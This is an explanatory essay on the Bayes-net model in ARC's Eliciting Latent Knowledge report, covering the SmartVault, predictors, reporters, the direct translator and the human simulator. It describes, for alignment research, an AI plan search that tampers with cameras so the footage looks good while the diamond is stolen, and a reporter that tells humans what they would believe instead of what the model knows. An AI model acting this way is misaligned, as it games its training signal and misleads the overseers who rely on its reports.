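# The Bayes-net model of eliciting latent knowledge: predictors, human models, direct translators and human simulators

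## Background: asking a prediction model what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including things that the people questioning it cannot see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano ran. To make the problem precise, they imagined an AI that predicts the future using a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, and a human who thinks about the same events using a different Bayes net. They used this model because one can write down what an honest answer would be and how a trained system might come to give a different one, but they did not offer it as a description of real neural networks or people.

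### The SmartVault

A diamond sits in a building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators that can combine in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them. A trained model, the predictor, takes the first part of the video, b, and a candidate sequence of actions, a, and predicts the second part of the video, v. Its output is P(v | b, a), the probability of each possible continuation. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure tries many action sequences to find one whose predicted video gets a good rating.

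This loop refers only to video of the diamond, not to the diamond itself. The difference hardly matters for plans simple enough for a person to follow, but the search also covers plans that no person could follow. One of these might swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. "Tampering" here means any event that makes the observations look good regardless of what is really happening. It doesn't require an intent to deceive. The search ranks plans by their predicted video, and if real thieves are hard to stop, tampering may be the easiest way to get a good video.

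Christiano and colleagues think it is worth adding more sensors, perhaps cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on this. It may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they dislike the owner having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. A human inspector who visits the room and writes a report also counts as a sensor, since in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

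Their alternative is to ask the predictor. They argue that if it correctly predicts what the camera will show after the camera has stopped showing the room, it must in some sense know that this has happened. The strength of this argument depends on the plan. A predictor could learn that a familiar action precedes a familiar picture without representing a theft. If the plan is long and novel, it is much harder to see how the predictor could be right without working out the steps in between.

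The questions can be simple, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They are about the room rather than the AI's intentions, and the owner can reject a plan based on a single "no", even without learning how the trick would have worked.

A variable is latent, or hidden, relative to a particular agent. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the 2021 report never specifies whose latent variables it is about. They define a variable as observable for an agent if the agent has immediate access to it when making a decision, and latent for that agent otherwise. They find that all the difficulties in the 2021 report arise where a variable is latent for the human developers, and it may well be latent for the AI too. One of their examples is a drone that streams camera and laser-ranging data to its operator. Neither directly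 observes the shapes of nearby objects, but the drone can interpret the raw laser points and the operator can't. Similarly, the predictor has no view of the diamond's pedestal that the humans lack, but it is better at working out from the video and the actions what must be on it.

### The reporter and the baseline way to train it

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as running in two stages. It first infers what is happening, then turns the result into a video, though a real model may not divide so neatly. They add a second output, the reporter, which shares the first stage and uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in human language.

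The reporter still needs training, but nobody can reliably answer the questions that matter most. A plan good enough to fool the owner will also fool the people labelling the training data. The baseline strategy therefore trains the reporter only on questions that humans can answer confidently. For example, a weak AI could control the actuators, so that people can tell everything that happened from the video and the actions. The weak AI may sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but only in ways that are extremely obvious to the people watching. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy cases will continue to answer honestly in the hard ones.

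That hope has some basis, because the predictor has to understand the situation anyway, and translating that understanding into words might be the most natural way to get the easy questions right. Christiano and colleagues set aside arbitrary counterexamples, such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then says "banana", since they expect ordinary regularisation (pressure in training towards simpler or smoother solutions) to get rid of them. They worry about a reporter that works out what a human would say after seeing the video, because it would be just as natural to learn as the translator. To show that this is a real possibility, they needed a predictor whose workings they could spell out completely, and they chose one that does inference in a Bayes net.

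### Bayes nets from the beginning

A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows between them. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second. No path along the arrows may lead back to its starting point, so the diagram is a directed acyclic graph. Each variable has a probability distribution given the values of its parents, or an unconditional distribution if it has no parents.

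Take a very small vault with three yes-or-no variables: D, the diamond is present; C, the camera works; and V, the video shows a diamond. Arrows run from D to V and from C to V. Suppose that the diamond is present with probability 0.9 and that the camera works with probability 0.95. A working camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one. A broken camera is usually stuck on old footage, and shows a diamond with probability 0.8 whatever is in the room. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

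These local facts fix the probability of every complete state of affairs, which is what "joint distribution" means. To get it, multiply each variable's probability given its parents:

P(D, C, V) = P(D) × P(C) × P(V | D, C)

| Diamond present | Camera works | Video shows diamond | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.855 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0 = 0 |
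| yes | no | yes | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.036 |
| yes | no | no | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.009 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.95 × 0 = 0 |
| no | yes | no | 0.1 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.095 |
| no | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.004 |
| no | no | no | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001 |

In general, the joint probability of variables x₁ to xₙ is the product over all i of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ). Factoring the probability this way saves almost nothing with three variables. But with thirty yes-or-no variables, a full table needs over a billion numbers, while a net in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 240.

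The net needs fewer probabilities than a full joint distribution because some arrows are missing. It has no arrow between D and C, so in this net the diamond's presence and the camera's health are independent. That assumption is reasonable if cameras fail only by accident, but bad if a burglar, or the vault's own AI, breaks the camera to take the diamond. In that case the net would need at least one more variable, the action sequence, with arrows into both D and C.

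Conditioning means fixing the variables one has observed and recomputing the probabilities of the rest. If the video shows a diamond, we cross out every row of the table where it doesn't. The remaining rows add up to 0.895, and dividing each by 0.895 makes them add up to 1 again. The diamond is present in 0.891 of that 0.895, so its probability has risen from 90% to about 99.6%. The rest of the probability, less than half a percent under this net, is on the one row where the camera is broken and the diamond is gone. A search for good-looking videos can end up in exactly this kind of row.

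Now suppose the video shows an empty pedestal. The probability that the diamond is there drops to about 8.6% (0.009 out of 0.105). If the owner then learns that the camera is broken, the probability returns to 90%, because a broken camera carries no information about the room. D and C were independent before the video was seen. Once the video is known, learning about one changes the probability of the other, so conditioning can make variables dependent even when there is no arrow between them.

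Running a net forwards is easy. We can draw D and C, then draw V given their values, to get a random sample from the joint distribution. A net of any size needs only one such pass from parents to children. Inference, which means computing the probabilities of unobserved variables given the observed ones, generally has to work backwards as well, from effects to possible causes. This required adding up four rows in the small vault, but with a hundred unobserved yes-or-no variables there are about 10³⁰ rows.

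One could instead sample forwards and keep only the samples that match the evidence. For the empty pedestal, about one sample in ten would survive. But if the evidence is one particular video out of 2^1,000,000 possible ones (the figure Christiano and colleagues give), practically none would survive. They describe the difficulty as finding the best explanation for what one saw, and drawing random worlds is a hopeless way to do that.

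Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference in arbitrary nets is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that worked for every net would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Approximate inference is NP-hard too, according to a 1993 proof by Dagum and Luby listed in CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*. Both results concern the worst case. Some classes of net are easier, as *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out, and NP-hardness does not by itself prove that the time needed grows exponentially.

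The predictor in the SmartVault has to reason both backwards and forwards. It fixes b and a, infers the hidden state of the building from the first part of the video, and then predicts v from that state and the planned actions. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues write, one can imagine it listing every possible world and computing each one's probability, though an approximate method would be more realistic. With either method, if it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the distribution it has inferred over its variables must reflect the tampering somewhere. In this test case, the vague claim that the predictor "knows" about the tampering becomes a claim about the probabilities of particular nodes.

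### Where the model came from

An earlier version of the vault example, without the diamond but with the same failure, appears in Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021). An AI predicts camera observations from its motor actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans that look good to them. The predictive model captures more of reality than the raters understand, and the search finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to stage a convincing false scene for the cameras.

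The two kinds of answer come from another post of the same year, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021). Christiano imagined training one AI both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world, using only questions that humans can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, it ought to tell its owner about the merger. Christiano called answering honestly to the best of the AI's ability the "intended policy". The "instrumental policy" answers well only because good answers earn a low loss (the error score that training reduces), so it begins to answer badly wherever people cannot tell good answers from bad. The main example is predicting what a human would say. Christiano gave two reasons why training might favour this policy. It would reproduce any predictable errors in the human labels, and an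 AI that already has to predict people could reuse that machinery, whereas putting its own thoughts into words might require new machinery.

A follow-up post on mismatches between world models removed the second of these reasons and found that a problem remained. Suppose the human thinks in rigid objects and the AI in small parts that move continuously. To answer in human terms, the AI must translate from its model to the human's. Even for an AI with no other reason to model people, the simplest way to do this may be to generate the video and then infer which states in the human's model could have produced it. This method gives wrong answers whenever the video is misleading.

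The December report replaced this post and expressed the two world models as Bayes nets. The intended policy became the direct translator, a reporter that translates the predictor's values into human terms. The report replaced the instrumental policy, which covers any way of gaming the loss, with one specific mechanism, the human simulator, which runs human inference on the predicted video. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues give much of the credit for this question to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had worked on it for years under the name "ontology identification".

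### A builder and a breaker

The nets play a particular role in the report, and it is easy to misread them without it. Christiano and colleagues present their research as a game. A builder proposes training methods, and a breaker looks for a way in which each could fail. With the baseline strategy, a round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes to train the reporter on questions that humans can answer confidently.
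2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce there, the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, the human simulator.
5. The builder may object that the scenario is implausible, and may demand more detail in the hope of exposing a contradiction.

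If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another test case; otherwise, the builder needs another method. ARC later offered cash prizes for new builder moves, according to the reading list *AI alignment research links*.

The breaker needs only one coherent world in which the method fails, even an unlikely one. *My research methodology* gives three reasons for this strict standard. Thinking up a failure story is quicker than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice, toy cases are easier to reason about, and a method that survives every story has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. Christiano estimated a 25 to 50% chance of finding a method that appears to work in this sense, and reported that many people consider the task impossible.

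A story still has to be coherent, and *My research methodology* describes one that was not. In it, an AI predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. This is impossible because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. Christiano repaired the story by giving the AI a model that was lower-level than the human one, or simply alien to it, and the same difficulty in eliciting the AI's knowledge came back.

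For the breaker's bad reporter to count, Christiano and colleagues also require that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A case where someone steals the diamond and leaves a fake qualifies, but one where the diamond's carbon atoms are replaced one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond was gone.

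Under these rules, a method that fails on Bayes nets cannot be said to work regardless of how the predictor reasons internally. The failure doesn't show how often the method would fail on the networks people actually train, where Christiano and colleagues expect the reasoning to be far messier. Success on Bayes nets would not be enough for the builder to win, because they would then move on to other kinds of predictor and eventually to experiments.

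## The two models: the predictor's net and the human's net

The predictor's net and the human's net both include the first part of the video (b), the action sequence (a) and the second part of the video (v). Each net also has its own nodes, which are latent for whoever reasons with it. Their values are z in the predictor's net and h in the human's. P_P denotes probability according to the predictor's net, and P_H according to the human's. Christiano and colleagues let the predictor's nodes represent anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a single wire.

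### Predicting a video and labelling one

In this notation, the predictor's route from b and a, through the hidden state of the building, to a distribution over v is:

P_P(v | b, a) = Σ_z P_P(z | b, a) × P_P(v | z, b, a)

The sum runs over every possible setting of the predictor's latent nodes. The predictor multiplies the probability of each setting by the probability that the setting would produce the video v, then adds up the results.

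Suppose robbers are approaching and the search proposes a long action sequence that nobody can understand. The numbers are again invented, and z takes only three values to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Hidden state of affairs | Probability given b and a | Probability that the video shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Robbers stopped, diamond safe | 0.03 | 1 |
| Diamond stolen, camera replays old footage | 0.95 | 1 |
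| Diamond stolen, camera works | 0.02 | 0 |

The predictor gives a 98% probability to a video that shows a diamond, although the diamond has only a 3% chance of staying in the building.

Unlike the predictor, a human labeller sees b, a and v together, so they don't have to forecast the outcome. They explain it by computing P_H(h | b, a, v), then read the answer off the nodes the question concerns. In Christiano and colleagues' illustration, two of the human's nodes, h₃ and h₄, determine the answer.

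Christiano's earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, has a compact formula for the same procedure:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question and ω is what the human observed. The variable s is a whole history of the world in human terms, and O(s) is the observation that s would produce. The inner part is Bayesian inference, and the function Answer turns the resulting beliefs into words. The answer need not be yes or no, so when asked about a cat, this idealised human might reply that "there was until recently, but it probably left just now".

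### What the nets need not share

In that post, the human and the AI have separate spaces of possible histories but share one space of observations. The Bayes-net version keeps this arrangement. The variables b, a and v mean the same thing in both nets, but the nets can differ in their latent nodes, arrows and probabilities.

A missing node usually looks like noise. If the AI's model contains bacteria and the human's doesn't, people in the human's model fall ill at random. A missing arrow can cause larger errors. The three-variable vault net described earlier could serve as the owner's net. It has no arrow from the action sequence to the camera, because it treats camera faults as accidents. When a diamond appears on screen, the probability that the diamond is present is about 99.6% under that net. Under the predictor's net, given the same video and the plan above, it is 0.03 / 0.98, or about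 3%.

An event that appears in both nets can be random in the human's net but determined in the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues give an example set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor's latent state is the full history of every cell. The humans in this world see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects. One is a catch-all category called "active", which at each step has a 10% chance of turning into something stable and a 2% chance of emitting a small moving object. In the predictor's model, the starting cells determine when these events happen.

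In the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, gradient descent (repeatedly making small adjustments to a model's parameters to reduce its error) produces the predictor's net by rewarding good predictions. The human's net contains everything people understand after AI assistants have helped them run experiments and weigh arguments, within a limited computing budget. The hard case arises when the predictor's net accurately reflects some feature of reality that even this improved human net lacks. People could understand the feature with more time or help than the budget allows.

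Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true structure of the environment from the AI's beliefs about it, but give both the same variables. An AI in their framework can be wrong about how sunshine affects a thermometer, but it can't lack the concept of sunshine. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. The 2021 model instead has two sets of beliefs, P_P and P_H, with different variables. It has no symbol for the vault itself, so neither P_P nor P_H is the truth about the diamond. These differences make it better suited to studying translation but less suited to specifying when an answer is true.

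### Why tampering leaves a trace in z

A short calculation shows why a predictor that expects a diamond on screen because of tampering must reflect the tampering in its distribution over z. Suppose the video can show an absent diamond only if the camera is showing something other than the room. Then

P(video shows diamond) ≤ P(diamond present) + P(camera not showing the room)

In the example, the left side is 0.98 and the probability that the diamond is present is 0.03, so the probability of false footage must be at least 0.95. The net may still have no single node that represents tampering, because the 0.95 might be spread over many combinations of voltages and memory contents, none of which means anything to the owner on its own.

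A predictor that wrongly believed the plan would stop the robbers would forecast the same video, with no trace of tampering anywhere. We can't tell the two predictors apart from one accurate forecast, but we probably can from many. Suppose the trick works only on an old type of camera, and b shows which type the vault has. The mistaken predictor will wrongly expect the new cameras to show a diamond too. To match the other predictor's accuracy, it would have to believe that robbers give up only in vaults with old cameras, and it would need a similar exception for every other detail the trick depends on.

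Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but their informal signs of it fit this reasoning. They look for a feature of the AI's computation that is robustly correlated with the fact, and that correlation should be the reason the AI achieves a lower loss. The AI's output on the given input should also score much better than it would have if the fact had been different.

A net could also bypass z with an arrow directly from a to v, but this shortcut, mentioned earlier, is plausible only for familiar plans.

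### The variational-autoencoder version

No computer could list a probability for every possible video, so Christiano and colleagues also describe a predictor that one could actually train. It is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that explains each observation by means of a vector of hidden numbers. That vector now plays the part of z. A single set of parameters, θ, controls three components:

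1. The prior, p(z | b, a), is a distribution over what will happen, given the first part of the video and the plan.
2. The posterior, q(z | b, a, v), is a distribution over what did happen, once the second part of the video is available as well.
3. The decoder, p(v | z), turns a hidden vector into a distribution over videos.

All three are autoregressive, which means they generate their output one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. This makes it easy to draw samples and to compute the probability of any particular output.

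The decoder receives only the hidden vector z, so the direct arrow from a to v is gone, and anything b and a imply about the coming video has to pass through z. This still doesn't guarantee that z describes the vault. The decoder would work just as well if z merely stored the coming video, and any reasoning about robbers would then happen in the network that computes the prior.

Ideally, training would maximise log p(v | b, a), the log-probability of the video that really followed. Computing it would mean summing over every possible z, so training maximises a lower bound instead:

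log p(v | b, a) ≥ E_q[log p(v | z)] − KL(q(z | b, a, v) ‖ p(z | b, a))

E_q is an average over vectors drawn from the posterior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The loss is the right-hand side with its sign reversed. Each training step takes a recorded triple of b, a and v, draws a z from the posterior, measures how improbable v is under the decoder given that z, and adds a penalty for the gap between the posterior and the prior. It then adjusts θ to reduce the total. The loss is therefore low when the distribution over z inferred after the video accounts for the video and differs little from the one predicted beforehand.

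The three-state example illustrates the bound. After a video that shows a diamond, the exact posterior is about 0.031 for a safe diamond, 0.969 for the replayed footage and 0 for the theft on a working camera. Every z drawn from this posterior gives the video probability 1, so the first term is zero. The divergence is ln(1/0.98), or about 0.020, so the loss equals −ln 0.98, which is the predictor's surprisal for the video. Any other posterior would give a higher loss.

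Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode departs from this bound in one place. It scores the decoder on a z drawn from the prior, which is probably a mistake. With this scoring, the posterior would play no part in explaining v, and training could remove the divergence by making the posterior ignore v and copy the prior.

Training the reporter also starts from a recorded triple (b, a, v). A human looks at the triple and asks a question that seems to have an unambiguous answer. The procedure draws z from the posterior and gives the reporter only the question and z. The human then grades the reply. In one grading scheme that Christiano and colleagues suggest, an answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than some alternative and 0 otherwise, so people don't have to agree on a single correct wording.

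To ask about a plan that nobody has carried out, we can sample z from the prior, decode it into a video, and give the reporter the question along with the same z. The video and the answer are then about the same imagined future.

### One sample, one world

The reporter gets a single draw from the distribution, and that draw sets every component of z. In the example, the draw is one row of the table, so either the robbers failed, or they took the diamond and the camera is replaying old footage, or they took it in plain view. The predictor's uncertainty appears as variation between draws. If the owner asks the same question about a hundred draws from the prior, an honest reporter will say the diamond is safe for about three of them. Some vagueness can remain within a draw, because z may leave small details of the video to the decoder.

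Sampling all the components together also preserves the connections between them. Separate probabilities, such as 97% for a missing diamond and 95% for replayed footage, would not show that the footage is replayed only when the diamond is gone.

Answers about one definite world are also easier to grade. Suppose the diamond stays in the room, and a reporter had given that a probability of 10%. A grader can't call this unambiguously wrong, since unlikely things happen. But a reporter that describes one world drawn from the posterior has to say whether the diamond is there, and the grader can mark it down if it says the diamond is gone when the grader can plainly see it. In the Game of Life example, by contrast, the reporter receives the whole distribution and answers with a probability.

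A drawback of sampling z is that the reporter's answers can vary with z even if the reporter doesn't understand z. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the predictor's latent state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds that a human would think compatible with the video.

### The simplifying assumptions

The model rests on several assumptions, most of which Christiano and colleagues state openly. The objections to them come later.

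- Both sides reason with Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues think their arguments carry over at once to richer probabilistic models, and they expect but don't show that the basic idea also applies to non-Bayesian ones.
- All humans share one net. Real people understand different things, so in practice each would label the cases that they understand, and "the human's net" would be an informal combination of what they all know.
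- Each question concerns a single node, such as the diamond's location. This is a convenience. Christiano and colleagues let an answer draw on several nodes, and they point out that a realistic human net would have no single node for the location, since there isn't always exactly one diamond to locate. Friedl and colleagues do build the restriction into their definition, where a question names one variable and asks for its value.
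- Humans label only the cases in which they are confident, and in those cases they are right.
- The AI chooses its whole action sequence at once and watches the result afterwards. A real vault would act, look and plan again. Christiano and colleagues think that this complicates the search for plans but leaves the rest of the argument alone.
- Both nets reflect the same underlying reality, so that some mapping leads from z to h. The Alignment Research Center calls this mapping direct translation, and does not know how to carry it out.

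## The direct translator: carrying the predictor's values over to the human's nodes

The direct translator is the reporter that Christiano and colleagues want training to produce. It takes the predictor's values z, works out what value each of the human's nodes should have, and then answers the question from those nodes in the way the human would. The translation map f does the middle step:

h = f(z)

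Each human node has its own component of f, a function that takes the values of some of the predictor's nodes and returns one value for that human node. The component for whether the camera is working might use only a few thousand voltages.

If the predictor is uncertain about z, the translator is uncertain about h. The probability of a particular h is the total probability of every z that f sends to it:

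P(h | b, a) = Σ P_P(z | b, a), summed over every z with f(z) = h

Once the second part of the video is available, P_P(z | b, a, v) takes the place of P_P(z | b, a).

This example uses the plan from the last section, but the 95% chance of replayed footage is now split between two tricks. The owner's net is the small one with a node for the diamond and a node for the camera.

| Predictor's values z | Probability given b and a | f(z): diamond present | f(z): camera works |
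|---|---|---|---|
| Robbers stopped | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| Diamond stolen, old footage written into the camera's memory | 0.60 | no | no |
| Diamond stolen, old footage fed in through a spliced cable | 0.35 | no | no |
| Diamond stolen, camera untouched | 0.02 | no | yes |

Both tricks translate to the same state, "no diamond, camera not working", so the reporter adds their probabilities, 0.60 and 0.35, and gives that state a probability of 95%. It gives a 3% probability to the diamond being there.

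The translator uses the human's nodes and their possible values, but not the human's arrows or probabilities, so P_H does not appear in this calculation. The diamond and the camera are independent in the owner's net but closely linked after translation. The probability that the diamond is present and the camera works is then 0.03, twenty times what independence would give (0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015).

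In the row with the spliced cable, f must set "camera works" to no, even though the camera itself is fine. In the owner's net, a working camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one, so the combination of a working camera, a missing diamond and a video of a diamond would have probability zero. The node has to stand for everything between the room and the screen, so f must set it according to its role in the human's net, even where its label suggests something else.

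### Looking for the diamond point by point

In Christiano and colleagues' example, the human has one node for where the diamond is, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor has a separate node for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. To translate, f loops over the points until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options that point falls under, and sets the human's node to that option.

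Suppose one draw of z has glass on the pedestal and a diamond two kilometres away, inside a canvas bag on the back of a running man. Then f returns "Inside a robber's pack", and the reporter answers that the diamond is not in the vault. The answer is the same even if the video shows a perfect diamond on its pedestal, because the loop doesn't use the video.

The vault is a fixed region, but a pack moves, so f has to find the packs and the robbers among the other points before it can determine whether the diamond is in a pack. The lookup is easier in this example because the predictor has "diamond" as a possible value. If its nodes recorded only atoms, f would also need a rule for which arrangements of carbon count as a diamond.

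For the Game of Life world, Christiano and colleagues wrote the translator as pseudocode. Each kind of object that the humans recognise corresponds to an exact pattern of cells. One kind, for instance, has five cells and moves diagonally. To find the probability that such an object will be at a certain place and time, the translator uses the same sum as before. It goes through every cell history to which the predictor assigns some probability, checks whether the pattern is there at that time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories where it is.

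### When z does not settle h

So far each z has fixed a single h. This can fail if the human's net is finer than the predictor's in some respect. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, without referring to what any individual person believes or wants. A question about one person's beliefs might then have no definite answer in z. In such cases f has to return a probability for each h:

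P(h | b, a) = Σ_z P_P(z | b, a) × f(h | z)

For example, suppose two robbers take part in the theft, and the owner's net has a node for which of them carries the diamond. The predictor doesn't track this because it makes no difference to the video. If f splits the probability evenly, each robber has the diamond with probability 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.485.

z doesn't contain the even split, so it isn't clear where the split should come from. It could come from P_H, but then that part of the answer is the human's guess and not something the predictor knows. Relying on P_H in this way leads, at the extreme, to the human simulator. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano writes the simulator as a map from a state in the AI's model to a probability distribution over states in the human's. So a definition of the direct translator has to say which map from z to probabilities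 over h is correct.

Probabilities also don't help when the human's categories are vague. Christiano's example is Alice, who has a small number of unusual bacteria in her lungs that won't make her ill. The human's model has only "sick" and "not sick", and it isn't clear which f should choose. An answer of 50% would suggest there was something left to find out. Christiano would prefer the AI to mention the complication, even if it can't explain its full model, but he doesn't think safety depends on this.

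### What makes a translation correct

Christiano and colleagues compare the translator to a dictionary. Its entry for "diamond in the room", for example, might be a test of whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes have the same value. The test works only if the translator interprets those two nodes correctly, and something has to determine what they represent.

They suggest, in a footnote, linking the two nets through the world itself. Both nets make good predictions, presumably because each corresponds to reality in some way. A correct f combines the two correspondences, going from the predictor's values to the state of the world they describe, and from there to the values of the human's nodes that describe the same state. In the table above, some large set of voltages and memory contents corresponds to a camera whose memory someone has overwritten. The owner's "camera not working" covers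 that situation, so f should map those voltages and memory contents to it.

They admit that they can't say precisely what these two functions should do in general, or even why we should expect them to exist. The Bayes-net model contains only the two nets, so whatever makes f correct lies outside the model.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that the builder and breaker can play without a general account of correct translation. The breaker needs only some cases where the right translation is obvious, such as the Game of Life. If a training method produces the wrong reporter there, it has failed, whatever the right philosophy of representation is. A method would have to work in all such cases before it was worth looking for ones where it isn't clear what the reporter should do.

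I think this would be a fair reply even from a sceptic's point of view if the aim were only to refute training methods.

The definition is less useful for checking a reporter attached to a real network, because it provides no way to recognise the correct f when nobody knows what the network's internal values represent.

### Why go through the human's nodes at all

The predictor already has the information in z, so it may seem wasteful to fill in the human's nodes before answering. The difficulty is that the question is in human language, and its words refer to things in the human's model. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives this formula for the intended answer:

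IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The primes mark the AI's versions of the human's probabilities, histories and observation function, and c is the map this report calls f. The AI infers what happened in its own terms, c translates the result into the human's terms, and Answer puts it into words exactly as it would a human's beliefs.

Extending Answer to work directly on the AI's states instead would mean building in how diamonds, robbers and cameras appear in z, which is the information f contains. Christiano assumes that translating first is the simplest way to answer arbitrary questions. With twenty human nodes, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to ask about, and the same twenty components of f cover them all. The human's net is also enough for the training data, because the human used it to produce the labels.

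As Christiano points out, the reporter only has to perform the combined operation from the AI's beliefs to the answer, so it doesn't need a separate layer that lays out the human's nodes one by one. A network that took a shortcut would still count as a direct translator if its answers always matched those obtained through h.

### Honest answers can be false

A direct translator gives a wrong answer when it correctly translates a false belief. In the earlier example, the predictor wrongly believes the plan will stop the robbers. If it gives the diamond a 97% chance of staying in the vault, a direct translator attached to it will report that the diamond is safe, even though the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues accept that if a human operator thinks of a trick that fools even the AI, the direct translator will get the answer wrong too.

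Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truth with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats a mistaken call. Another has linesmen who are always right, but he believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest but wrong. The first lacked information that nobody in his position could have had, while the second had all the information he needed but a bad model of where it came from. A predictor can make either kind of error, and f can't correct it.

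Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also define honesty in a way that allows for mistakes. They call a predictor honest if its outputs are calibrated and don't depend on the effects its answers will have. Such a predictor can still be wrong because of a badly specified model, too little data or a poor prior, and limited computing power adds further errors.

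The rules of the ELK game allow for this, since the breaker has to show that the model knew its answer was wrong. A solution would tell the owner what the predictor believes about the vault, which is useful only to the extent that the predictor is good.

Even an honest reporter needs to know what kind of answer the owner wants. Friedl and colleagues point out that a question about something uncertain could be a request for a probability or for a best guess. If the diamond has a 3% chance of being there, "3%" and "no" are both honest answers. Their formal definition of honesty uses the best guess.

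### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to what they call narrow elicitation. A question qualifies if it already means something to the human and the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. The human doesn't have to be able to follow the events. A theft might exploit physics nobody has discovered, but anyone can understand what it means for the diamond to end up outside the room.

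The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts or decide cases where the words have no clear meaning. If something happens that the human's model can't represent, the reporter may attribute it to chance or say that something "beyond my ken" has occurred.

The reporter's main purpose is to check whether the ordinary explanation of what the camera shows is true. Suppose a predicted video shows people who look safe and happy. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on with their lives, and a working camera filmed them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or filming automata, actors trained to look happy, or people whose neurons are partly controlled by tiny computers. The reporter must distinguish the ordinary explanation from all of these alternatives, but it doesn't have to identify which one is true.

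Christiano and colleagues test this standard on several borderline cases. In one, the AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, while the human thinks of solid objects that persist. The human asks whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. If nothing has happened to it, the answer should be yes, even though the AI's model contains no persistent object. The human uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05, and that explanation is correct.

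If someone swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That answer would also be wrong if someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. People could argue about whether the result was the same chair, but the question of why it looks the same would still have a clear answer.

The same approach separates two cases in which Bob has tiny machines in his brain. In the first, Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Even if the machines influenced his choice, the reporter may still attribute it to randomness, because the human had no more detailed explanation in mind. In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. This time the human does have an explanation in mind, that Bob knows the answer and is willing to give it. If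 a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the word itself, the reporter would be wrong to say that he answered Paris because he learned it at school.

In a harder case, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the humans blame miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation the humans have for such a pattern. Christiano and colleagues think the reporter should say that miasma was present, because something real produces these patterns and "miasma" is the humans' word for it. But if a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, the reporter should say there was no miasma, since the pattern would resemble the usual one only by coincidence.

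This fits badly with the idea of translating through reality. In reality, no bad air causes flu, so a strict translation might always be "no miasma". To get the answer they want, f must pick out whatever plays the role that miasma plays in the human's model, much as it did with the camera and the spliced cable. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if a variable corresponded to nothing in the AI's model, but they leave the question open by giving both sides the same variables. Christiano and colleagues would not use miasma as a counterexample to a training method, because the human theory is too thin to support unambiguous statements and they regard the question of what to say about it as philosophical.

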